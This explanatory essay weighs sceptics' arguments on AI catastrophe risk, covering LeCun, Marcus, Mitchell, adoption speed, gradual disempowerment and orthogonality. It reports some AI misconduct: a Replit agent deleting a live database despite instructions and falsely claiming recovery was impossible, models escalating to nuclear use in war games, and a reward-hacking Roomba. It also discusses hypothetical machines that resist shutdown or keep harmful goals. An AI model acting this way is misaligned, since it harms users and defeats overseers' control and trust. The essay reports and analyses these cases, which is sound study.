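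Those are short waits, and the same formula gives roughly 85% and 76% for the next fifty years. But Lindy's law is a guess based only on how long something has lasted. The estimate would be too short if human-level AI required three such discoveries instead of one, or if each were harder than the last. Alexander answers the second worry by noting that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, and AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate. He also expects a shorter delay between discovery and use than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up and companies now have the computers. His figures are too rough to plan around, but they do show that the need for a new paradigm is a poor reason to be confident that human-level AI will take many decades.

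### LeCun on scaled-up language models

Among sceptics, LeCun separates the two factors most clearly, in a 2023 interview with Griffiths. He called language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". Anyone who believed that scaling them up would lead to human-level intelligence would have to conclude that the resulting systems would be unsafe too. LeCun did not believe it, because he thought language models lacked essential components. He therefore considered the risk from human-level language models high if they were ever built, but the chance of their ever existing very low.

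LeCun has mostly kept to this position. According to a June 2026 report in 鉅亨網, *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he thinks language models cannot be made reliable and safe, because they have no built-in way to check their output against the facts and nobody can guarantee that their actions as agents won't have unforeseen consequences. He mentioned coding agents that had wiped a hard drive by mistake. In Seoul in October he sounded more relaxed. 박 reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible if fine-tuning is enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that can act on its own.

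His forecast for language models has changed more. In 2023 he bet that they would disappear within five years. According to the 2026 report, he now expects them to last as the part of a larger system that handles language, code and mathematics. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he calls them a dead end only as a way to superintelligence. If so, the systems that replace today's language models may well still contain parts that he considers unsafe.

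Anyone who shares LeCun's opinion of language models but is less sure that they will fall short of human level has reason to worry. With even a 20% chance that they reach it, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, the risk from language models alone is 10%. Both figures are invented, since LeCun has given neither. His reassurance about language models depends entirely on a technical forecast. Alliancy similarly observes that he and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now disagree about whether the technology can lead to the danger at all.

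### What a delay would buy

A sceptic can reply that if dangerous AI is decades away, researchers have time to learn how to control it and governments have time to build institutions. Suppose this lowers the conditional risk from 10% to 5%. The fifty-year figure in the example then becomes 85% × 5%, or 4.25%, which is less than half of the original 9.5%. Doubts about understanding would then considerably lower even the long-run estimate.

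Byrnes accepts part of this. He thinks humanity is very badly prepared but is making slow, steady progress, so he would much rather have dangerous AI later than sooner. However, the 5% is hard to reach because it is an average across early and late arrivals. Even the persuaded reader in the example gives dangerous capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, when there will have been little extra time to prepare. If conditional risk is still 10% in those cases, it must fall to about 2.3% in the later ones for the average to reach 5%.

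A delay also helps only if people use it. Someone who takes the doubts as proof that nothing needs to be done will not fund the research that was supposed to lower conditional risk. Byrnes compares this to fire safety in modern cities. Fires rarely spread there, so an outside observer may reasonably consider the danger small, but the observer can relax only because the fire chief thinks about it constantly.

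Another difficulty is that LeCun, in his comparison with turbojets, argued that engineers cannot make a machine safe before they have invented its design. If he is right, the years before the invention are of limited use for safety research. The time between the invention and widespread use would matter most, and Alexander expects that to be short. A government could still use the earlier years to set up a regulator or train inspectors, even before it knows exactly what they will inspect.

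LeCun told Griffiths that people would not build human-level AI if it proved impossible to build safely. He recalled the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers abandoned as too dangerous. Tegmark was much less hopeful. He said researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies had done both under commercial pressure. Abandoning AI would also mean giving up far more money than abandoning the nuclear car did.

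Doubts about language models can also change which precautions make sense, even if they barely change the risk. Byrnes thinks a pause in training very large models would probably help if language models lead to transformative AI. If they don't, he expects a pause to be counterproductive, because it would push researchers towards the better algorithms that he thinks transformative AI requires.

### Whether a different kind of system would be safer

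LeCun is also optimistic because he thinks the systems he expects to succeed would be safer than language models. In a Paris talk that the linguistics blog Language Log transcribes in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for AI that is "controllable and safe by design", rather than made safe by fine-tuning afterwards. He proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. Before acting, such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of various sequences of actions. It would discard every sequence that broke a safety constraint and choose the remaining one that came closest to its goal. 鉅亨網 reports that he admits this could fail if engineers specified the goal and constraints badly or if the system predicted wrongly. He argues that engineers could find and correct these faults, unlike the errors of a language model.

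If LeCun is right, a shift away from language models would lower conditional risk as well as delay capable AI. Byrnes expects the same shift but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks LeCun's plan would produce human-level systems that pursued their own interests with callous disregard for people, and he would be slightly less concerned if language models turned out to be sufficient. In the 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer began by expressing surprise that Anthropic's coding agent had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes still gave a high probability of doom, because he expects the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different and ruthless.

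No experiment can yet settle this, because nobody has built a human-level system of either kind. LeCun said in 2023 that he had not built his solution and did not know whether it would work. He admitted that it could fail through wrong predictions or a badly specified goal. A better model of the world would make wrong predictions rarer, but it would not correct a bad goal, and the system would pursue that goal more effectively.

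### Abilities that never arrive

The long-run figures in the example are based on the assumption that most obstacles are eventually overcome. Landgrebe and Smith reject that assumption because they think no computer will ever have human-level intelligence. Someone who gave their argument a 50% chance of being right, and who thought a catastrophe required such intelligence, could not put the chance of its arriving by any date above 50%. If she put the risk of catastrophe at 10% once it arrived, her overall estimate would never exceed 5%.

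An argument of this kind lowers estimates of long-run risk only if it covers every possible design. Byrnes thinks it obvious that computers will eventually run algorithms like the brain's, at much greater speed and in enormous numbers. Landgrebe and Smith reject that premise. Evidence that language models fail at word puzzles or misread images does not help decide between them, because both sides can accept it.

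### Doubts that raise conditional risk

Doubts about machine understanding could raise conditional risk as well as lower it or leave it unchanged. The cognitive scientist Marcus has long criticised language models for their lack of understanding, and they alarm him. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he argues that it hardly matters whether the models are "smart", because they lack the common sense to refrain from harm and companies have given them access to the internet. LeCun's remark about agents that wipe hard drives suggests the same worry on a smaller scale.

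If poor understanding makes a capable system more dangerous, the person in the example should adjust both factors. If she lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 from 60% to 30% and raises conditional risk from 10% to 20%, her overall risk is 30% × 20%, or 6%, the same as before. Over fifty years, a much smaller increase in conditional risk would cancel the reduction. Her doubts lowered the chance of arrival only from 95% to 85%, so raising conditional risk from 10% to just over 11% would return her overall risk to 9.5%.

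## The case that competent systems with poor understanding are more dangerous

Marcus's worry is much older than language models. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) set out most of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, when the most impressive learning machines played draughts. Wiener pointed out that draughts programs learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. He was answering the many people who assumed that a machine could produce only what its makers put into it, and so would stay under their control. The same programs were clumsy at finishing games they had nearly won, because they kept to one strategy even when few pieces were left.

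Norbert Wiener concluded that a machine can outdo people at a task just by being faster and more precise, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. If it finishes before people can work out what it is doing, their power to switch it off is of little use. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

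The phrase people now use for such machines, "competence without comprehension", comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what a number is. Dennett used "comprehension" to mean roughly a grasp of the reasons for what one does, and he thought it came in degrees. He wrote in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that he feared people would overestimate how much their machines comprehend and give them authority far beyond their competence. He did not much fear machines more intelligent than people.

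The economist Sendhil Mullainathan wrote that he was "far more afraid of machine stupidity than machine intelligence", because a machine can make a great many good decisions and then fail spectacularly in a rare case that its training data did not contain. Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage with approval near the end of her 2019 book, and *Aaron reviewed Artificial Intelligence by Melanie Mitchell*, a reader's review, reproduces it. Mitchell, one of the leading sceptics about superintelligence, therefore accepts that a lack of understanding can itself be dangerous.

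In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Marcus applied the idea to chatbots. He agreed with LeCun that language models are not on the road to general intelligence, but he worried about "Mediocre AI", unreliable but widely used systems with access to other software. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Most of the harms he described, such as fraud and terrorist propaganda, were cases of misuse. One of his examples was the story of GPT-4 tricking a worker into solving a CAPTCHA, but Mitchell later found that GPT-4 had a great deal of human help.

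Marcus said only that the probability of any of this was not zero. A few months later he told an interviewer that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", and worried more about systems that nobody controls very well (Taipei Times, 2023). His 2026 essay on the panic among employees at OpenAI and Anthropic makes much the same argument, but by then companies had given the models the access he had warned about.

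### How a good record can lead to a large failure

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, describe a loan-approval program that studies millions of small consumer loans, all recorded in the same format, and learns to pick out the good ones better than any person could. They call this impressive but brittle. The program has a "comfort zone" that is hard to describe and easy to leave, and an executive who asks whether a program that works in Britain will also work in Brazil can't get a satisfying answer.

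Suppose the bank uses the program in Brazil anyway. Its record in Britain is excellent, so the managers let it approve loans without review. Some Brazilian applications are unlike anything in its training, but the program has no way to flag them, and their scores look the same as the ones that turned out to be right. It approves thousands of loans before the first borrower misses a payment. If other banks have bought the same program, they are making the same mistakes at the same time, so they cannot cover one another's losses.

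The danger depends on the program's success in Britain, because a program that had failed there would never have reached Brazil. An equally skilled program with better understanding might have noticed that the new applications were strange and passed them to a person. In this respect, high competence with poor understanding is worse than either low competence or good understanding. Making a system more reliable can even increase the total harm, if people respond by handing over many more decisions or more important ones.

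Machines often fail to recognize strange cases because they have learned something other than what their makers intended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* describes an example from Mitchell's book. A network that seemed able to tell whether a photograph contained an animal had learned to look for blurred backgrounds, which nature photographers tend to produce when they focus on an animal. The network would therefore treat a blurred photograph of an empty field as an ordinary case.

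Separate programs may share the same faults, as copies of one program do. Six of the seven models in the car-wash study favoured walking however the question was phrased. A hospital that asked a second model to check the first might get the same wrong answer twice and become more confident in it.

*Viewpoint*, an essay on AI accidents, cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems if people run them for long enough. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. The essay warns that AI systems are becoming more complex and will increasingly interact with one another directly.

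### Go programs and the positions they misjudge

Go provides unusually clean evidence because researchers can repeat a failure thousands of times without hurting anyone. An early sign came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In the game Lee won, he played a surprising wedge in the middle of the board at move 78, and AlphaGo replied badly. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still around 70% after the mistake and collapsed only about eight moves later.

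The 2022 attack on KataGo exposed a much larger error of the same kind. A competent amateur can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger as the attacking program surrounds it, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays very high until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the method without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games.

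KataGo's developers then added positions with the dangerous ring to its training, and the program learned to handle the original attack. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that won 91% of games against that version and 78% against a program built on a different type of neural network. The second result suggests that the weakness does not come from one design alone.

These games strongly support part of the mechanism, which is that a program can be superhuman on ordinary cases, fail badly on a strange one, and give no sign of doubt. But KataGo had played an enormous number of games before 2022 without anyone treating the ring as a serious problem, and it took a program trained for the purpose to find it. Such a flaw is more likely to matter where someone is looking for it, as an enemy would in a war, than where strange cases arise only by chance.

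### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Chance can also produce strange cases. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

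Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames, at a time of year when the sun, clouds and satellites were unusually aligned.

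Oko was not a learning machine, and its record was too short to justify much trust. But its failure closely matches the later steps of the mechanism. The case was unlike those its designers had planned for, and the system did not flag it as unusual and reported the result with full confidence. Unlike the computer, Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would be for, and therefore of what one would look like.

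It is unclear how close the world came to war, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles. The incident supports keeping a person who understands the situation between a warning and a response. It is also evidence that people did so in 1983, when the pressure to react within minutes was about as strong as it has ever been.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

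Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had nobody in Petrov's position when its software began buying and selling rapidly on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, technicians had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, where an old, unused function remained. Trading orders meant for the new code switched the old function on.

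A function in Knight Capital's trading software was meant to send out small orders until a customer's larger order was complete, but an earlier change to the software had stopped it from receiving the signal to stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Internal emails had flagged an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction too.

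A human trader who noticed he was filling the same order for the thousandth time would have stopped. The software had no representation of what the orders were for. Like Oko, it was ordinary software, so the case shows what speed and authority can do without understanding, but gives little evidence about whether modern AI lacks understanding. Someone could argue that a present-day language model watching the trades would have raised the alarm within seconds.

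The damage was severe for Knight and small for everyone else. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and a rival acquired it the next year.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building an application with a language-model agent from the company Replit, which writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent said this was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

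The agent had access to important data because it had been useful, and Lemkin had been enthusiastic about it a few days before. Its confident but false statement about recovery could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating test databases from live ones so that an agent could not do this again.

The precaution was standard in software engineering, and Replit had left it out of a product it was already selling. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did harm on a larger scale, though it is less clear that a lack of understanding caused it.

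### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Wiener considered a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival.

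In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in such games. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries. All five models sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. One justified this by saying that many countries had such weapons and that it might as well use its own. That model had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and nobody is likely to deploy it.

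Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer test for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

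The 95% figure is alarming, but it is weak evidence that poor understanding makes competent systems more dangerous. Payne found that the models reasoned with some sophistication about deception, reputation and what their opponents believed. They may have understood the game quite well and treated it as a game, in which nobody dies and the point is to win. A human player might do the same. The result fits Wiener's worry about the rules for victory better than it fits Mullainathan's worry about stupidity.

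No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use them. A more realistic concern is a model that summarises intelligence or proposes options for an officer who has ten minutes to decide and less reason than Petrov had to distrust the machine.

### Whether the accidents would stay small

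None of these failures was a catastrophe. Knight's owners lost their money, Lemkin recovered his data and Petrov's superiors did not start a war. People also learn from such failures. Replit changed its product, and regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Aviation became very safe by learning from accident investigations. If AI accidents are usually limited and people correct the causes, the accidents may be frequent and damaging without adding up to a catastrophe.

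That is a strong objection, and the historical record supports it. But it holds only if the early accidents are small enough to survive and similar enough to the later ones for people to learn the right lesson. Wiener's remark about learning from real nuclear wars shows why the first condition can fail. The second failed at Knight, whose accident came two years after the Flash Crash, when the whole industry had been thinking about runaway trading software. The circuit breakers did not prevent it, because they responded to sharp moves in a share's price and did not limit the orders that one firm could send by mistake.

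How dangerous software is depends largely on what people connect it to. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) imagined cheap, printable drones that fly around killing people. He thought it would make little difference whether terrorists, an AI program or a random process directed them, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Lanier was criticizing people who worry about AI, and he wanted them to worry about the drones. But his example is equally a reason to doubt that a system must understand much to be lethal, because a random process understands nothing.

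This route to catastrophe therefore requires people to give unreliable systems control over something that can kill on a vast scale or bring down essential services. Whether they will do so depends at least as much on institutions as on machines.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed argument that systems with poor understanding won't be used for high-stakes decisions. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the most modern methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside the tests.

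They expect this caution to last. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce it for medical devices, and companies have reason to be careful because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors "to make business sense". A system would also have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

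Self-driving cars fit this account. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done well. Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety contributed to both failures. They add that a system can be kept under control without a person approving every action. Engineers can limit what it has access to, monitor it for odd behaviour, make its actions reversible and have it default to a safe state when something breaks.

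Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI adoption is slow with an example that also counts against their view, because hospitals had adopted a tool that worked poorly. The health-software company Epic sold the tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the facts it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in warning the doctor. Like Mullainathan's machines, it passed the early tests because they resembled the data it had learned from.

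Requiring systems to succeed on minor tasks first has the same limit. It will screen out a robot that steals paperclips, since that fault shows up at once, but not a system with a fault like KataGo's, which appears only in positions that ordinary play hardly ever produces. A long record of success on minor tasks also persuades people to hand over major ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and pressures of its own, so their argument does not cover the cases most like Petrov's. They accept that a faulty agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They blame that scenario more on concentrated power than on the AI, and want to prevent it by keeping control of technology spread out. Spreading control would also help prevent copies from failing together, unless the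 separate companies all built on the same few models.

### Competition and errors that cannot be undone

People sometimes deploy AI systems before they are reliable. *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that strong incentives are spreading AI despite its fragility, and that its failures will put lives at stake as health care and security come to depend on it. A company that replaces careful staff with a cheaper and slightly worse system can undercut its rivals, who then have to do the same. The switch is profitable if the savings exceed the part of the damage that the company itself has to pay for.

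Narayanan and Kapoor list past races to the bottom on safety among steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers, and argue that such races end when regulators make companies bear the cost of their accidents. They admit that this has not happened with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Their remedy should work for an AI system that crashes a vehicle, but it is less promising for one that makes thousands of slightly bad decisions about people's loans or medical care, because no single decision looks like an accident.

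Making a company pay afterwards is also useless if the damage is too large for anyone to pay. Knight could lose no more than everything it had, and the same limit would apply to the operator of a system that set off a war or released a pathogen. The operator would therefore have far too little financial incentive to prevent the disaster. Regulators would have to prevent it with rules set in advance, which they can write only for failures they have imagined.

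These replies make it plausible that companies will give some important tasks to systems that aren't reliable enough for them. They don't show how often this will happen in the few areas where an error could kill millions. Nuclear command has been among the most cautious adopters, and the worst known failures of its warning systems did not lead to a launch.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose influence without any accident. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but they work better when institutions depend on the people who use them.

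If AI systems do this work more cheaply, the dependence fades. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might be as unresponsive to its citizens as some oil-rich governments are to theirs. The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written media could make the new arrangements seem natural. Individuals could object at every stage and still be at a disadvantage if they opted out, since their competitors would not. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and so in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

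The argument requires systems that can replace people, whether or not those systems understand what they are doing. Lanier described a mild version in 2014. Recommendation programs choose people's books, music and partners, and people accept the choices partly because they cannot see what they would have chosen otherwise. He called the likely result "mass incompetence" and contrasted it with the killer machines of the Terminator films.

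Mitchell rejects the premise about replacement. She told Griffiths in 2023 that she did not expect AI to become autonomous enough for it in the near future. Her objection is stronger here than against the argument about accidents. A brittle system can cause an accident as soon as someone trusts it, but it cannot fully replace a workforce if people still have to handle the cases it gets wrong. Those people keep their knowledge and some of their bargaining power.

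The Swedish payments company Klarna illustrates both tendencies. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. Klarna had handed over the work before the system was good enough, which is consistent with the argument from competition. It also noticed the problem and partly reversed course, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But people who depend on a welfare office or a court usually can't complain and go elsewhere, as Klarna's customers could.

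Slow adoption is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about accidents, because disempowerment of this kind is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI as it takes over other work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. That would preserve human influence only if the supervisors could still judge the results and had the authority to reject them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who must approve every decision tends to start approving them without scrutiny.

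## Whether a system that understood people would avoid harming them

Wiener's bottle factory and Knight Capital's trading software did damage because neither understood what its owner wanted. Some sceptics find this reassuring, arguing that software so limited could never overpower humanity, and that a machine clever enough to do so would also understand what people wanted from it.

### A dilemma about paperclips

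Nick Bostrom imagined someone giving a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes control of the world's resources and turns them into paperclips, and humanity dies out. Sceptics reply that a machine which thought its owner wanted this would be too stupid to defeat the people who tried to stop it, since any machine clever enough to defeat them would know that the owner wanted office supplies and also wanted to live.

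The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they need an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet so dim that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a brilliant machine and forget to include it. He finds it just as implausible that people able to design an all-powerful machine would give it control of the world without testing it. Even extensive testing can miss a serious fault, though, as it did with the Go program KataGo.

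His claim about misunderstanding is harder to answer, but another passage in the same essay undermines it. To show that intelligent machines would not crave power, Pinker argues there that goals are separate from intelligence. Like LeCun, he traces the human drive to dominate to evolution, and he adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a machine could interpret an instruction perfectly without having the goal of doing what the speaker meant. Pinker could reply that engineers would give the machine the right goal, but then the machine's intelligence would not guarantee its safety, which would depend on the engineers' success.

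### Mitchell on goals and upbringing

Melanie Mitchell avoids this difficulty because she denies that goals and intelligence are separate. In her 2019 reply to Russell's book, she wrote that a generally intelligent machine will develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence as it takes part in human society, rather than simply having them inserted. She expected common sense, values and social judgement to temper how it pursues them. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she also said in the 2021 debate that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman.

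Mitchell set out the scientific side of the argument in a 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* The essay opens with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old computer that tried to guess what the user had intended to type. Mitchell accepts that machines are often bad at guessing what people mean. For example, one programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

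She does not accept that a much more intelligent machine would make the same sort of mistake on a vast scale. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until people supply them.

Mitchell's evidence comes entirely from human beings, who acquire intelligence and values together through evolution and upbringing. This shows one way to produce a general intelligence, but it is weak evidence that there is no other way, particularly when engineers build machines so differently. When Harris (2021) asked her in a podcast interview, *Existential risk from AI*, whether she thought general intelligence required some socialisation, she said she suspected so but might be wrong.

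In the same interview, Harris suggested that the real worry was a machine that found a subtle, unforeseen solution with terrible side effects. Mitchell agreed that this was a good counterargument. She compared it to Bitcoin, whose very clever inventors may not have foreseen how much energy it would use, and said that machines already cause harm in this way. As in her 2019 book, she worried more about unintelligent machines than about superintelligence.

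### Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the sceptics' suspicion into a charge of bad logic. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
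3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, because some combinations, such as great intelligence and the goal of becoming stupid, may not last.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if each refers to a different kind of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. A machine with far more of it than people have might well escape human control. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, and it would be just as effective if its makers had told it to lose. Because "intelligence"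 means something different in each premise, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon argue that using instrumental intelligence throughout would not repair the argument, because a chess program that deals only with the board cannot threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity and that people could switch it off. That would mean considering things outside the game, as an adult does when deciding that it would be kinder to let a small child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could consider its power supply would never consider whether winning at chess matters.

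Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo. People who warn of catastrophe suppose that this program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill all humans. Yet they seem to suppose that it could never conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

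They still say that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also say that they may be wrong and that the stakes make the question worth investigating.

### Knowing what people want without being moved by it

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell answers an earlier version of the dilemma from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the program may understand them perfectly well. If its objective leaves out something that people value, damage to that thing does not count against a plan, however accurately the program predicts it.

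Russell calls a system intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By that definition, an intelligent system can have a terrible objective. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing to go to addresses that are divisible by 17. But a car is the kind of narrow system that Müller and Cannon would call merely instrumental. Mitchell could accept the example and still deny that much can be inferred from it about a mind able to run a government.

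Steven Byrnes's example in *Munk AI debate*, the high-functioning sociopath, is better because it involves a general intelligence. Byrnes divides common sense into facts about what is, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and facts about what ought to be, such as that it is bad to murder a friend and take his things. High-functioning sociopaths are good at the first kind and know about the second, but the second does not motivate them. Byrnes expects AI to be like this unless researchers find new technical ideas and make a specific effort to prevent it. Such a system's moral common sense would affect its choices only where breaking the rules would get it caught.

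Harris put the sociopath objection to Mitchell. She answered that sociopaths are a poor analogy for machines, because they still have emotions, grew up among other people and have only some deficit, while machines have no biology or upbringing. These differences are real, but they do not help her argument much. If someone with a human brain and a human childhood can still lack concern for others, then socialisation does not guarantee concern, and there would seem to be even less reason to expect it from a machine with a less human history. Mitchell conceded that sociopaths can be fairly intelligent, function well in society and do great damage.

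When Harris asked whether caring for others was the critical part of general intelligence, she put more weight on the ability to model other people, including their goals and motives. That ability is useful to anyone who wants to help people, but con artists also need it to deceive them.

### Whether a machine would change its own goal

Häggström (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since people can and it would have every ability they have, but he does not think reflection would usually change them. Suppose a machine with the goal of making paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Adopting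 the new goal would almost always lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps the old one.

There are exceptions, but they prove rather little. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine gives up its original goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

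This also gives him an answer to the question about arbitrary lines. The Go program can think about whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but the correct answer depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins", the program can correctly answer no. If it means "better by human standards", the program can answer yes and keep cheating, because its goal does not include human standards. Greater intelligence helps the program answer correctly in either case, but it does not change what the program does about the answer.

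The argument works only for a machine with a single fixed goal that it uses to judge everything, including the goal itself. People, by contrast, have many conflicting goals and revise some in light of others. Häggström admits that he partly assumes what he needs to prove. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not see that its goal was a poor one, Häggström replied that a machine that did so could not have had that goal to begin with. His reply holds only if stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

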